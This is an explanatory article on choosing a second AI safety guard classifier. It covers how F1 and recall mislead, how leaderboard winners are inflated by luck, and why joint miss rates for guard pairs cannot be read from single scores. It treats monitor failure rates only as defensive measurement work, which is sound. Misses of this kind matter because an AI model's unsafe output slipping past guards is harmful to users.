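# Choosing a second safety guard: why leaderboard scores mislead, and when results for pairs of guards are needed

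## What does a guard leaderboard report, and what does a buyer of a second guard need to know?

A safety guard is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Researchers and vendors also call it a guardrail model, a moderator or a monitor. Most guards are language models that a company has trained further for this task, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The operator of a chatbot runs the guard alongside the model that answers users, and blocks whatever the guard flags.

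Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a company that tests AI models, describes two positions for a guard. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so it can stop a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around the main model's safety training) early and save the cost of running that model. An output guard reads the response and is useful mostly when an innocent-looking request has produced a harmful answer. One guard can score the prompt and the response in a single call.

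Some operators put two guards at the same point, usually in the hope that one will catch what the other misses (Karne 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). The simplest way to combine them is the OR rule, under which the pair flags an item if either guard flags it. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, a component for the gateway through which a company's requests reach its models, works this way. It sends each request to every configured guard at once and rejects the request if any guard blocks it. Because the guards run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest one. Traefik lists the arrangement under "defense in depth", the security principle of layering several protections.

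NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* describes a similar setup, with a content-safety check and a second check that keeps a customer-service bot on topic. These checks do different jobs, so neither could replace the other. Choosing a second guard is harder when both guards do the same job and the operator wants to know what the second would add. Under the OR rule, an unsafe item gets through only if both guards miss it (a joint miss). The pair therefore catches at least as many unsafe items as the first guard alone, but it also raises at least as many false alarms.

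An obvious way to pick a second guard is to take the highest scorer on a public leaderboard, excluding the guard already in use. How the scores are calculated shows what that choice relies on.

### How the scores are built

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 400 of them unsafe and 600 safe. A team already runs guard A and can afford to add one more, either B or C. Each guard, run alone on all 1,000 prompts, produces these results:

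| Guard | Misses (of 400 unsafe) | Recall | False alarms (of 600 safe) | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 60 | 85% | 30 | 5% | 0.883 |
| B | 40 | 90% | 24 | 4% | 0.918 |
| C | 56 | 86% | 36 | 6% | 0.882 |

A miss is an unsafe item that the guard doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a safe item that it does. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. Guard A flags 340 of 400, so its recall is 85%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags, which is 5% for A. Some tables instead report specificity, the share of safe items left unflagged, which is 95% for A. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read a model's reasoning as well as its answer, links a high false-positive rate to harmless content being blocked and a high miss rate to users seeing unsafe content.

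F1 folds both errors into one number. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. In counts,

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms).

For B that is 720 / (720 + 40 + 24), or 0.918. B has the best F1 in the table, the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, so no weighting of the two errors would put C ahead of it. C is almost level with A, missing four fewer unsafe prompts but raising six more false alarms.

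F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally, even if one is worse for the operator than the other. It also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items in the benchmark. If B kept its 90% recall and 4% false-positive rate on a set in which only 7% of prompts were unsafe, its F1 would fall from 0.918 to about 0.74 (own calculation), because there would be more false alarms relative to the number of unsafe prompts it caught.

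F1 can also mean more than one number. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper presenting a compact guard of that name, reports three versions. On one robustness test, F1 is 0.852 for the unsafe class alone and 0.866 when averaged over the unsafe and safe classes. On responses, unsafe-class F1 is 0.756 in one test harness and 0.671 in another, with different rows scored in each. That 0.085 gap is larger than most gaps between neighbouring guards on a leaderboard, so F1 figures from different tables are hard to compare.

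Many guards give each item a score, such as the probability that it is unsafe, and the operator sets the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Some guards output labels instead, and the operator makes the same trade-off by choosing which labels to block.

How a benchmark counts a guard's borderline label can change the guard's rank a lot. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall. Qwen Guard, which came first, labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe, which gave the guard a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 68.8%. Had they counted it as safe, recall would have been 46.8% and precision 89.1%, and the guard would have come tenth. The published figures imply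 a false-positive rate of roughly 46% when controversial counts as unsafe and 7% when it counts as safe (own calculation). Some of those false positives may be due to how the samples were labelled, since every safe sample comes from a single dataset in which an automatic toxicity score decided the label. Still, ranking first on recall is a weak reason to install a guard that flags nearly half of the safe samples.

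The order also changes with the metric. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety has the highest F1 in the same table at 0.761, just ahead of Qwen Guard at 0.756. One remedy is to set each guard's threshold so that they all flag the same share of safe items, then compare recall. Karne does this with thresholds that flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

### Two public comparisons

GuardBench is a benchmark of 40 datasets by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, with a public leaderboard. Its table listed 15 guards in October 2025, ranked by average F1 (shown here on a scale of 0 to 100). These are the top five and one guard from further down:

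| Rank | Guard | Average F1 | English prompts | English responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.38 | 90.09 | 86.22 |
| 2 | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.51 | 90.37 | 84.25 |
| 3 | Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 84.78 | 87.97 | 85.53 |
| 4 | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 84.33 | 87.31 | 85.51 |
| 5 | NVIDIA Aegis Defensive 1.0 | 82.20 | 85.00 | 78.72 |
| 11 | MD-Judge v0.1 | 74.32 | 86.11 | 85.87 |

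Each column rests on more than 30,000 items. The average is the plain mean of six columns: the two shown, plus prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Prompts in those four languages therefore make up two thirds of the average, and English responses make up one sixth. This weighting is reasonable for a European operator but odd for a company that wants to screen a chatbot's English output. MD-Judge is second of the 15 guards on English responses, about a third of a point behind the leader, but it ranks eleventh overall because it scores between 66 and 72 on the four other languages. The top two guards also swap places if only English prompts count.

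The leaderboard's only accuracy measure is F1, so a reader cannot tell whether a guard's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. In October 2025, the heading for fine-grained results still had "Coming soon" under it.

Vendors treat the ranking as a contest between single products. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places and called the results further confirmation of the models' capabilities. That is relevant to a company choosing its only guard. But if a company already runs Granite Guardian 3.1 8B and wants a second guard, the next three entries in the table come from the same family, and the table doesn't show whether they miss the same prompts as the guard it has.

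The Artificial Analysis comparison is smaller and more detailed. The company produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, several of whose guards are among those tested, and states that it carried out the analysis independently. As of June 2026 it covered 7,232 prompts from three datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts scored | Contents | Share of prompts | Weight in the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | synthetic and human-written prompts | 23% | one third |
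| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real user prompts from a chatbot demo, about 7% toxic | 70% | one third |
| XSTest | 450 | hand-written prompts, 250 of them safe but containing alarming words | 6% | one third |

The headline number is again an average F1. It weights the datasets equally, which keeps ToxicChat from dominating but means that each XSTest prompt moves the average far more than a ToxicChat prompt does. The next section covers how far chance alone can move scores on sets of this size.

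Artificial Analysis reports F1, recall and specificity, and it measures latency by sending each guard the same 450 prompts one at a time. It scored only prompts, not responses. Some of the guards take a written policy at run time. Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for those guards, so their scores partly measure how well that policy suits the datasets. It published the wording, so an operator with a different policy can judge how far the results apply to their own case.

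Its advice to buyers is sensible for a first guard. It argues that no single guard is best, and that a clinical tool should favour recall while a consumer chat product should favour specificity. It adds that latency and cost often decide between guards that are accurate enough. *CircleGuardBench*, another guard benchmark, gives a similar list of what matters most in production: how well a guard blocks harmful content, how fast it responds and how well it resists jailbreaks. Neither list includes overlap with a guard already in place.

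Neither GuardBench's leaderboard nor the Artificial Analysis comparison gives results for any two guards used together. Artificial Analysis explains that input and output guards should catch different failures, but it measures each guard separately. It names four directions for future benchmarks (conversations with tool use, images and audio, policies supplied at run time, and cost), none of which is testing guards in pairs.

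The missing figures could be calculated without new test runs. Bassani's *GuardBench*, the Python library behind the leaderboard, requires a function that returns the probability that each conversation is unsafe. Anyone who runs two guards through it on the same datasets can set a threshold and count the unsafe conversations that both miss. Averaging the results for the public table removes this information.

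### What the second guard has to do

In the invented example, A already flags 340 of the 400 unsafe prompts, so a second guard can improve safety only by catching some of the 60 that A misses. The team needs to know how many of those 60 B and C would each catch. The table shows that B catches 360 of the 400 unsafe prompts and C catches 344, but not how many of those catches are among the 60 that A misses.

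Real guards can have very different strengths, which an overall score hides. Harsh and colleagues break recall down by type of harm. MD-Judge, fourth in their ranking, catches 99% of violent content but only 43% of profanity. EthicalEye, a far smaller model in eighth place, catches 19% of violent content and 92% of profanity. A team that runs MD-Judge and worries about profanity might gain more by adding EthicalEye than by adding WildGuard, which ranks third overall and catches 56% of profanity. This is uncertain, because EthicalEye also flags about 48% of the safe items in that benchmark against WildGuard's 41% (own calculation), and the scores for each category still measure each guard on its own.

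The team with guard A still has two questions about B's first place. B leads C by 0.036 in F1 on one set of 1,000 prompts, and it was picked because it had the highest score. How much of that lead would remain on a fresh set? Even if all of it remained, should a team that already runs one guard rank candidates for the second by their individual scores?

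## Why is the top score on a shared benchmark partly luck, and how much?

In the invented example, guard B catches 90% of the 400 unsafe prompts and guard C catches 86%. The benchmark's makers could have collected a different 400 prompts of the same kind, and on those B might have caught 88% or 92%. B's true recall is the share it would catch of all such prompts, and its published recall can be higher or lower than that by luck, depending on which prompts went into the set.

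For a guard with true recall p on n unsafe prompts, the standard error of its measured recall (the typical distance between the measured and the true value) is

s = √(p(1 − p) / n).

This comes to about 1.5 points for B and 1.7 points for C. If a team chose B before seeing any scores, luck would be about as likely to lower B's score as to raise it, and the score would be right on average. A team that picks B because it scored highest can't assume that its score is right on average.

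### How taking the maximum selects for luck

Suppose that k guards have exactly the same true recall. Each guard's measured recall is that common value plus an error, and the errors average zero with standard error s. The guard that comes top must be the one with the largest error, so its score exceeds its true recall by the size of that error. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

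expected overstatement = s × c(k),

where c(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Equally good guards, k | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(k) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), a probability theory paper, uses the same case of equal means to show that the bias comes from selection. The bias can occur even without cheating or prompts leaking into a guard's training data. The formula applies to any noisy score, including a score for a pair of guards.

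If ten guards all have a true recall of 88% and are tested on 400 unsafe prompts, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The top scorer will then show a recall of about 90.5% on average, which is 2.5 points too high (own calculation). A team that installs that guard will expect 38 misses per 400 unsafe prompts but get 48 on average.

How much the top score is overstated depends less on the number of guards than on the number of prompts. Going from ten guards to a hundred raises the overstatement by about 60%, while cutting the prompts from 400 to 100 doubles it.

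The guards all face the same prompts, which makes the true figure smaller than 2.5 points. If the set happens to contain many easy prompts, every guard's score goes up and the order stays the same. Only the luck that guards don't share can decide which of them wins. If the errors of any two guards have correlation ρ, the part that is a guard's own has standard error s × √(1 − ρ), and

expected overstatement = s × √(1 − ρ) × c(k).

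With a correlation of 0.5, the ten guards' winner is 1.8 points too high rather than 2.5.

Real guards also differ in true recall, which reduces the effect further, because a guard that is well ahead can win without luck. Smith and Winkler, who named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis, corrected a simulation error behind some of their published figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The corrected figures still show the expected disappointment shrinking as the true values of the options move apart. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, use this fact to build a confidence interval for the winner. Their method widens the interval only to account for candidates that had a realistic chance of winning, so it gives the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

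How much of B's lead over C would remain on a fresh set of prompts depends partly on how often the two guards disagree. B catches 16 more of the 400 unsafe prompts than C does. If their misses are unrelated, they share about 6 of them, which leaves 34 prompts that only B misses and 50 that only C misses. The 4-point gap then has a standard error of 2.3 points, so B's lead is 1.7 standard errors and could plausibly be luck. If they share 30 misses instead, only B misses 10 prompts and only C misses 26. The standard error falls to 1.5 points and the lead becomes 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly convincing (own calculation). A leaderboard would show the same recall figures in both cases.

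How much of a lead is luck also depends on how much the guards' true recalls vary. If those recalls have a standard deviation of t and the errors are independent, then on average a share t² / (t² + s²) of a measured lead is real. B's 4-point lead corresponds to a true lead of about 2.4 points if t is 2 points, and about 3.6 if t is 5 (own calculation). B is probably better than C on prompts like these, but by somewhat less than the table suggests.

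### An overstated score and a wrong choice

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the team chose badly. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two problems for companies that run randomised experiments and then adopt whichever option did best. They define overstatement as the winner's measured value minus the winner's own true value. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. They also use a third quantity, the winner's measured value minus the best option's true value, and the three fit together:

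overstatement − (winner's score − best true value) = regret.

If the winning guard scores 91% but truly catches 88%, and the best guard available truly catches 89%, the overstatement is 3 points (91 − 88) and the regret from choosing the winner is 1 point (89 − 88). The winning score is also 2 points above the best guard's true catch rate (91 − 89).

When all the candidates are equally good, the overstatement is largest and the regret is zero. With the ten guards above, the team expects 90.5% and gets 88%, but any of the other nine would also have given it 88%. Berman and colleagues' table of recommended methods lists "Does not matter" for regret when the options have equal effects.

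*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a near-tie, which is more realistic than an exact tie. Two models have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The worse model comes first in 43% of simulated benchmarks. The winner's score averages 51.5% and its true success rate averages 50.3%, so the overstatement is 1.2 points. The regret, which is the average true success rate lost by choosing the winner instead of the better model, is only about 0.2 points because the worse model is just half a point behind. With a true gap of 10 points, the overstatement falls below 0.01 points.

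The expected regret from choosing between two guards also has a maximum. Let d be the true gap and σ the standard error of the measured gap. The worse guard scores higher with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, so the expected regret is d × Φ(−d/σ). A larger gap makes a wrong choice worse but less likely. Expected regret is highest, at 0.17σ, when d is about three quarters of σ. For two guards with recall near 88% on 400 unsafe prompts and independent errors, σ is 2.3 points, so the expected regret is at most 0.4 points, or one to two prompts in 400 (own calculation). The maximum is somewhat higher with more candidates.

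On this evidence, luck alone does more to make a team overestimate the gain from the top-scoring guard than to make it pick a worse one. Correcting the scores wouldn't improve the choice much, since Berman and colleagues find that picking the highest measured value limits regret best whenever the options really differ. The correction is useful when the team is deciding whether to add the winner at all. A second guard adds cost and false alarms, and a gain that looks like 4 points may justify them when a gain of 2.4 does not.

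The regret calculated here measures only lost recall, though. The candidate with the highest recall may still catch fewer of guard A's misses than another candidate would.

### How large the bias is on real leaderboards

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement on actual leaderboards by resampling the published results. Their method, which they call RULER, needs the outcome of every model on every task. It estimates the correction for first place as follows:

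1. Put the outcomes in a table with one row per task and one column per model.
2. Draw a smaller set of tasks at random from the table, with replacement. For 500 tasks, the smaller set has 268. Keep each row whole, so that luck which the models share stays shared.
3. Rank the models on the smaller set. Take the one that comes first, and subtract its score on all the tasks from its score on the smaller set.
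4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. The result is the amount to subtract from the published top score.

The full set of tasks stands in for the truth, and each smaller set stands in for a benchmark. Using smaller sets deals with ties. Two equally good models will usually differ a little in the published scores by chance, and resampling all 500 tasks would treat much of that difference as real. In a smaller resample, the extra noise outweighs it. In a simulation where Xu and colleagues knew the models' true scores, the winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their correction reduced this excess to 0.21 points, while resampling the full number of tasks reduced it to 0.46.

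The same resamples show how stable each model's rank is. For each model, RULER records the range of ranks that covers the central 80% of the resamples. It then groups neighbouring models into a tier if their ranges all share at least one rank.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 points. Each leader comes first in about 30% of the resamples and the third-placed system in 26%, so the data barely distinguish the three. Thirteen systems share the leading tier. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

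Xu and colleagues ran the analysis on 14 benchmarks, none of them a test of guards. Half are in this table:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail service | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
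| Tau2-Bench, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds 1 point on seven. Several models share the leading tier on 12 of the 14. The largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks, as the formula predicts. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and models, but the correction is 2.2 points for retail and 0.2 for telecom. The telecom correction is smaller because the top model is well ahead of the others and its score is close to 100%, which leaves little room for noise.

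To check the method against data it hadn't used, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models on one half and scored the winner on the other, where it had no advantage from having been picked. The winner's score dropped by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. After the correction, the remaining discrepancy averaged 0.73 points. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier, so the drop on a full benchmark should be nearer 1.7 points (own calculation).

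The correction is less dependable for any single benchmark. It still left the winner's score 3.2 points too high on the LiveBench instruction-following test, and it subtracted 1.6 points too many on the airline test. It also tends to overcorrect when the leader really is far ahead. It is more useful for judging a small lead than for replacing the published score.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* finds that the listed winner is truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task, in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking of general language models. As a remedy, it proposes an established statistical procedure called multiple comparisons with the best. The procedure compares each model's gap to its strongest rival with the gaps that resampling the prompts would produce by chance. It discards the models that are too far behind and keeps the rest as possible winners,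 with an error rate that covers all the comparisons together. The resulting sets hold between 8 and 35 models and contain the true best model at least 95% of the time.

These percentages matter less to a buyer than they seem to. If 35 models perform almost equally, almost nobody will pick the best one, but a buyer who misses it loses very little. The finding does weaken any reason to prefer the first-ranked guard to the fourth when both fall in the same set. A team can then choose between them on other grounds, such as speed or what its first guard misses, and lose little recall.

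### How many candidates there really are

The overstatement depends on k, and the effective k is smaller than the number of rows on a leaderboard if the candidates resemble each other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies the practice of trying many prompts for the same model and reporting the best one's score. On three text-classification tasks and two small language models, pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. The expected maximum is 0.85 standard errors for three independent draws, compared with about 2.5 for a hundred. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction.

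According to the abstract, similarity between prompts inflates the bias, but the overshoot and the formula above both imply that similarity reduces it. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, and they added far less variety per prompt than hand-written or paraphrased ones.

Guards from different companies surely differ more than a hundred wordings of one prompt do, so their effective number should be closer to the number of rows. But some rows are closely related, such as the Granite Guardian versions at the top of GuardBench. The Artificial Analysis comparison also lists some guards twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off.

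Candidates that never appear on the leaderboard, by contrast, increase the part of the top score that is due to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second. If a guard's developer tries many training runs, prompts or thresholds on a public benchmark and publishes the best result, that score already contains a winner's curse before anyone compares the guard with others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds in simulations and tuning experiments that scores reported this way can be too optimistic and can change which system a team would deploy. It is unclear whether guard developers do this on the common safety benchmarks, but the test sets are public and nothing prevents it.

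### How noisy guard benchmarks are

Recall depends only on the unsafe prompts, and two of the three test sets in the Artificial Analysis comparison have few of them. The standard errors are therefore large (own calculation):

| Test set | Unsafe prompts | Standard error at 80% recall | Standard error at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | about 356 | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| XSTest | 200 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

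ToxicChat measures false alarms much more precisely than misses. It has over 4,700 safe prompts, so a false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

Averaging recall over three datasets reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. If about half of the WildGuardTest prompts are unsafe, a guard's average recall has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. If the top five guards were equally good, the leader's average recall would be about 1.4 points too high if the errors in their scores were independent, and about 1 point too high if those errors had a correlation of 0.5 (own calculation). The article's text gives no margin of error for any score, so a reader can't tell whether a one-point gap between two guards reflects a real difference.

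A benchmark as large as GuardBench nearly removes this kind of luck. Each column covers more than 30,000 items, so the standard error of a score is about 0.2 points, though this is approximate because F1 is not a simple proportion. Even if all 15 guards on the leaderboard were equally good, the winner's score would be only about 0.35 points too high. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B leads by 0.87 points on average, which is more than chance in the choice of items would easily produce. The 0.28-point gap between the top two guards on English prompts is less certain. It is about one standard error of the difference if their errors are independent, and more if they tend to fail on the same prompts, which seems likely because they are versions of the same guard.

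Other guard research supports the view that large test sets settle most comparisons. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares guards two at a time with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one guard gets right and the other gets wrong. In one comparison, a classifier called Mamba was right on 1,962 items that WildGuard got wrong, and WildGuard was right on 130 that Mamba got wrong. Of the 30 pairs tested, 29 differed by far more than chance would explain. But several of these comparisons were between Mamba and guards from 2024 that scored far below it, so they provide little evidence about the closely matched guards at the top of a leaderboard.

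Even when a benchmark has enough items to reduce item noise, the choice of datasets is a more serious source of luck. A buyer wants to know how a guard will do on their own traffic, which is in effect a new dataset, so the relevant sample size for GuardBench is its 40 datasets, not its tens of thousands of items. If the F1 gap between two guards varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gap over 40 datasets has a standard error of 0.8 points, and a lead of 0.87 points is barely more than one standard error (own calculation, with an assumed spread). Adding more prompts from the same 40 datasets would not reduce that standard error.

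Xu and colleagues tested how much such grouping can matter. On SWE-bench Verified, letting scores on tasks from the same software project vary together raised the correction for first place only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.9 reported for the two leaders is an average over the two places they share.) On the telecom test, grouping tasks by type of problem raised it from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although this is a rough check because there were only three groups. Guard benchmarks may well resemble the telecom case, because their datasets differ in what they count as harmful. The benchmark that Harsh and colleagues built is an extreme example, because all its safe samples came from one dataset and its false-positive rates therefore describe how guards behave only on that dataset.

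Labels are another source of variation. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, finds that public results for AI agents often don't settle the order of closely ranked systems, and that replacing the original labels with a substitute can change which system ranks first. A similar change of scoring rule moved Qwen Guard from first to tenth in Harsh and colleagues' ranking, a far larger shift than item noise could cause. On GuardBench's English prompts, the 0.28-point gap at the top equals about 80 items in 30,000, so a modest number of disputed labels could reverse it if they affected the guards unevenly.

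Repeated runs may matter less for guards than for chatbots. Artificial Analysis ran its guards at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But it also wrote a policy for some of the guards, and a different wording might still have changed the ranking. RULER would not detect this, because it treats the recorded answers and labels as fixed.

A search for an audit of this kind on a guard leaderboard found none. The nearest equivalent is in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guards that watch over AI agents as they operate a computer. It compares four guards two at a time by resampling the test items 10,000 times:

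| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over GPT 5.1 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT 5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT 5.1 over DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 over DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

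Gemini's lead is far too big to be luck in the choice of items. The order of the other three guards is unresolved, since each gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. If a team already running Gemini added the next guard on the list, it would be choosing GPT 5.1 based on a difference that this benchmark can't distinguish from zero.

Anyone with GuardBench's per-item results could run the same analysis on its 15 guards.

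## Why can single-guard scores not tell how two guards perform together?

Suppose a benchmark is large enough to remove nearly all the luck from the scores, and guard B catches 90% of unsafe prompts like those in the invented example, while guard C catches 86%. A team that runs guard A would still not know which one to add. Under the OR rule, the pair's recall depends on whether the two guards miss the same prompts, and one guard's recall shows only how many prompts it misses, not which ones.

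### The table for a pair

The team can find out by running the guards on the same 400 unsafe prompts and counting how their results coincide. Suppose that A and B give these counts:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 330 | 10 | 340 |
| A misses | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

A and C give these:

| | C catches | C misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 302 | 38 | 340 |
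| A misses | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

The joint miss rate is the share of unsafe prompts that both guards miss, and the union recall is the share that at least one of them catches, so

union recall = 1 − joint miss rate.

A and B miss 30 of the same prompts, so their union recall is 92.5%. A and C miss 18 of the same prompts, so theirs is 95.5%. On recall, C is the better addition by 3 points, even though B scores 4 points higher alone.

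A leaderboard gives only enough information to work out the totals at the edges of these tables, called the margins. The margins for A and B would be the same whether both guards missed the same 5 prompts or the same 35. With the margins and any one of the four inner cells, the team can get the other three by subtraction, so each pair has exactly one unknown number. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* expresses the four cells for patients with the disease in terms of each test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and one extra number for how strongly the two tests' results are related.

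### How far single scores narrow the range

The margins do put limits on the joint miss rate. If the first guard's miss rate is a and the candidate's is b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because every prompt that both guards miss counts toward each guard's own miss rate. The lower limit is above zero only if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, in which case the guards must miss some of the same prompts.

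The number of joint misses can be anything from 0 to 40 for A and B, and from 0 to 56 for A and C. Union recall is therefore between 90% and 100% with B, and between 86% and 100% with C. B has the better worst case, so a team that only needs a guarantee of 90% union recall could rely on B's score. But a team that wants the larger gain can't tell from these ranges which candidate to choose.

The ranges overlap for almost any two candidates. B is certain to be the better addition only if

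recall of B > recall of A + recall of C.

In that case, B alone would catch more unsafe prompts than A and C together, even if A and C never caught the same prompt. Since A catches 85% of unsafe prompts, C would have to catch fewer than 15% for this to happen, and a team would be unlikely to consider a guard that weak.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, provides miss rates for four real guards on the same items. The comparison covers six public benchmarks with about 200 items each, half of them harmful. Averaged over the six, WildGuard misses 10.9% of harmful items, Aegis 16.7%, Llama Guard 3 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. The limits for a team that already runs Llama Guard 3, and for one that runs WildGuard, are as follows (own calculation):

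| First guard | Candidate | Candidate's miss rate | Possible joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | 10.9% | 0 to 10.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Aegis | 16.7% | 0 to 16.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 0 to 34.5% | 17.3% |
| WildGuard | Aegis | 16.7% | 0 to 10.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 0 to 10.9% | 3.8% |
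| WildGuard | ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 0 to 10.9% | 5.5% |

Every range starts at zero, because even the two weakest guards' miss rates add up to only 84.7%, which is less than 100%. If the team already runs WildGuard, the strongest of the four, the range is the same for all three candidates, because the upper limit is WildGuard's own miss rate. The same happens whenever the first guard is better than all the candidates. ShieldGemma misses three times as many harmful items as Aegis, but it could still be the better partner for WildGuard.

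The ranges narrow under the mild assumption that the joint miss rate is at least a × b, the product in the last column of the table. The joint miss rate equals a × b when the candidate misses the same share of the prompts the first guard misses as of the prompts the first guard catches. The rate can be lower if each guard tends to catch what the other misses, but hard prompts are likely to be hard for both. *A Bayesian framework* rules out rates below the product for its medical tests. If the same holds for guards, the joint miss rate lies between the last column and the upper limit.

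For the team with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma is the weakest addition. It would leave at least 17.3% of harmful items uncaught, while Aegis would leave at most 16.7% and WildGuard at most 10.9%. The team still can't tell whether WildGuard or Aegis would be better. For the team with WildGuard, all three ranges still overlap.

The assumption could fail for ShieldGemma. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu finds that it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers a much broader range of harms. A guard that misses items because they fall outside its policy may still catch nearly everything within that policy, including items that are hard for another guard. Hu's paper has no results for pairs, but Hu has released each guard's verdict on every item, so anyone can count the items that both guards in a pair miss.

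Scores for separate types of harm can also narrow the range of possible joint miss rates. Harsh and colleagues' profanity scores imply that MD-Judge and EthicalEye would both miss between 0 and 8% of profanity, while MD-Judge and WildGuard would both miss between 1% and 44% (own calculation). The ranges overlap slightly, but the worst case is much better with EthicalEye. A team that already runs MD-Judge and cares mainly about profanity could reasonably add EthicalEye based on recall, without measuring the pair.

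### The correlation between misses

The unknown number in the table can be expressed as a correlation. Give each guard a 1 for every unsafe prompt it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The correlation between the two guards' lists of ones and zeros is called phi. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and positive if the guards tend to miss the same prompts. The covariance of the two lists is the joint miss rate minus ab, and their standard deviations are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Phi is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

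joint miss rate = ab + phi × √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

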